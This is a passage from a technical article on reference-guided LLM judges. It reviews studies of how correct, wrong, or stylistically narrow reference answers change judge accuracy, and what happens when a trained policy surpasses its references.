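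There is also evidence that a reference makes judges less superficial. In LLMBar-Adversarial, the worse answer departs from the instruction but looks better on the surface, for example because it has an engaging tone or better formatting. RefEval raised average accuracy on this dataset from 67.8% to 74.9%, and RefMatch raised it to 74.1%. The dataset tests whether a judge can resist attractive style in general, but not whether it favours the reference's style when both answers are good. One could measure that directly by rewriting each reference in another style and counting how many verdicts change.

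A model can also develop habits that don't come from the references. After training with BLEU, Qwen2.5-7B opened 27% of its answers with "Certainly!", a word that opened almost none of its answers before training and appears in under 1% of the references. After training with the reward model instead, it opened 35% with "Sure!". Chang and colleagues think that reinforcement learning amplified tendencies already latent in Qwen. Pairs built from a policy's own answers therefore still contain the policy's quirks, even though they exclude the reference writer's.

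### When the reference is wrong

If a judge gains information from the reference, it should also pick up the reference's mistakes. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 160 questions written by finance professionals and 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Experts marked 1,200 answers by six models as correct or incorrect, and five models then judged the same answers while shown different references.

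The table gives the judges' agreement with the experts as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It covers the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly:

| Reference shown to the judge | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Written by an expert | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o's answer, which experts had found correct | 0.61 |
| A reference for some other question | 0.50 |
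| None | 0.46 |
| The expert's reference, edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

Showing judges a wrong reference made their judgments far worse than showing them no reference, and worse than showing them an irrelevant one. It mainly led them to reject correct answers. Expert references and verified GPT-4o references gave similar results, within the margins of error, so a reference's correctness seems to matter more than whether a human wrote it.

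Krumdick and colleagues also separated the questions by whether the judge could answer them itself. When GPT-4o had to pick the correct one of two answers without a reference, its kappa was 0.78 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.30 on the others. On those harder questions, an expert's reference raised kappa to 0.83, but using GPT-4o's own answer as the reference lowered it to 0.16. A policy that judges itself is therefore likely to overlook the mistakes it tends to make unless it is given a correct reference.

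The references shown to a judge can be wrong. GPT-4's references for 15 of the 40 MT-Bench questions either gave the wrong answer or reached the right one through invalid reasoning. Shi and colleagues call the reference in the RefEval prompt "effective and factually correct", though nobody checked DeepSeek-V3's 60,000 answers before their training.

Krumdick and colleagues found that judges sometimes noticed an error in the reference and marked a correct answer as correct anyway, although most departures from a wrong reference were simple reasoning errors. Whether a judge may overrule the reference depends on its instructions, which differ across recent benchmarks. *Fin-RATE* (2026), which tests models on company filings, has three judges grade strictly by the supplied reference or context, without outside knowledge, so they must follow the reference even when it is wrong. The judge in *GPBam*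 (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, likewise grades how well an essay agrees with the model solution. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) gives its judge a list of criteria as well as a model answer, and reminds it that some questions have no objectively correct answer. Strict matching makes grades consistent, which suits an exam, but in training it would teach the model every error in the references.

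### Good answers that differ from the reference

A correct reference can mislead a judge too, because many requests have more than one good answer. *RevisEval* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a user asks for the word group to which "Happy, Joyful" belongs. One answer is "Happy -> Emotions", which leaves out "Joyful", and the other is "Emotions". People preferred the second. GPT-4's answer, used as the reference, was that the words are synonyms. Given this reference, the judge criticized both answers for not mentioning synonyms and picked the first.

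Their remedy is to write a new reference for each comparison. A model improves one of the two answers, chosen at random, using the other as guidance, and the judge uses the result as the reference. In the example, the new reference was "Emotions", and the judge chose correctly.

The benefit depends on how many good answers a task allows. For rating tasks, the table shows the rank correlation between GPT-4's scores and human scores (Kendall's tau, multiplied by 100). For AlpacaFarm, a set of general requests, it shows the percentage of pairs on which GPT-4 agreed with people.

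| | No reference | Fixed reference | Revised answer as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 34.6 | 41.5 | 40.7 |
| Summarization | 31.8 | 32.6 | 33.6 |
| Story writing | 23.8 | 17.6 | 25.1 |
| AlpacaFarm | 70.9% | 67.7% | 72.9% |

A fixed human reference helped the judge a lot on translation, where most good answers resemble one another. On stories, a human reference made the judge worse, and it hurt an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge much more, which fell from 25.7 to 8.8. Hong and colleagues saw a similar problem when they drew grading criteria from a single reference answer.

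Revised references fix the problem of variety but provide less knowledge. When the judge also revises the reference, it adds no new knowledge to the comparison, and mistakes it can't detect will remain. So this approach suits story writing better than the finance questions, for which a judge needs facts from elsewhere.

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *HREF*, found the same division with human references across 11 kinds of task. They collected four human verdicts on each of 1,752 pairs from annotators who never saw the reference. Giving Llama-3.1-70B the human answer raised its overall agreement with the annotators from 66.2% to 67.9%. Agreement rose from 64.8% to 73.0% for questions about a supplied text, but fell from 65.3% to 62.5% for brainstorming. Poems and other free writing were an exception to the pattern, as agreement rose from 64.1% to 70.3%.

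The smallest judge, another Llama model, did worse with the human answers (56.8%, down from 58.7%). Lyu and colleagues suggest that a judge needs a certain ability before it can use a reference. But small judges gained the most in the tests by Shi and colleagues. Their more explicit prompt probably explains part of the difference.

### A policy better than its reference

The trained models in the experiments by Shi and colleagues stayed well below DeepSeek-V3 on both benchmarks, so we can't learn from those results what happens when a policy becomes better than its reference, but the prompts give some cause for concern. If the policy adds a correct and useful point that the reference lacks, the judge is instructed to count it as a fault under both RefEval and RefMatch. If the policy corrects a mistake in the reference, a judge that checks facts against the reference will mark the correction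 as an error.

How often this produces a harmful pair depends on how consistent the policy is. Suppose the Southampton reference is wrong about buses, the policy names either cars or buses, and the judge always follows the reference on this point. A pair that favours buses over cars can arise only if the five answers disagree. This table compares that with SPIN's rule:

| Policy names cars | Reference always wins | Judge follows the reference |
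|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 50% of pairs favour the error | 94% |
| 80% | 80% | 67% |
| 95% | 95% | 23% |
| 99% | 99% | 5% |

While the policy is unsure, showing a mistaken reference to a judge does more harm than assuming that the reference wins, because the best and worst of five answers nearly always disagree. Once the policy is right more than about three quarters of the time, assuming that the reference wins does more harm. If the policy always names cars, showing the judge the reference does no harm on this point, because there is no wrong answer for the judge to prefer. SPIN's rule, which assumes that the reference wins, does the most damage in that case.

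The human answers in HREF offer more direct evidence that a reference can be useful even when it loses the comparison. Every judge that Lyu and colleagues tried strongly favoured the models' answers over the human ones in head-to-head comparisons, so most training pairs that put the human answer on the preferred side would have contradicted the judges. Yet showing the human answers to the larger judges made them more accurate, and helped more than showing them a model's answers. Judges tend to favour model-written prose, though, so their preference doesn't prove that the human answers were worse.

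According to *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's biases can cut the number of trusted labels needed by more than half. A verified reference can make the judge more accurate than the policy on a given question, but a reference from a model that the policy has overtaken probably can't. GPT-4o gained less than a point from its own answers, which suggests that such references add little. A direct test would keep training a policy after it surpasses its references, on questions with known answers, and compare RefEval with the same judge given no references.
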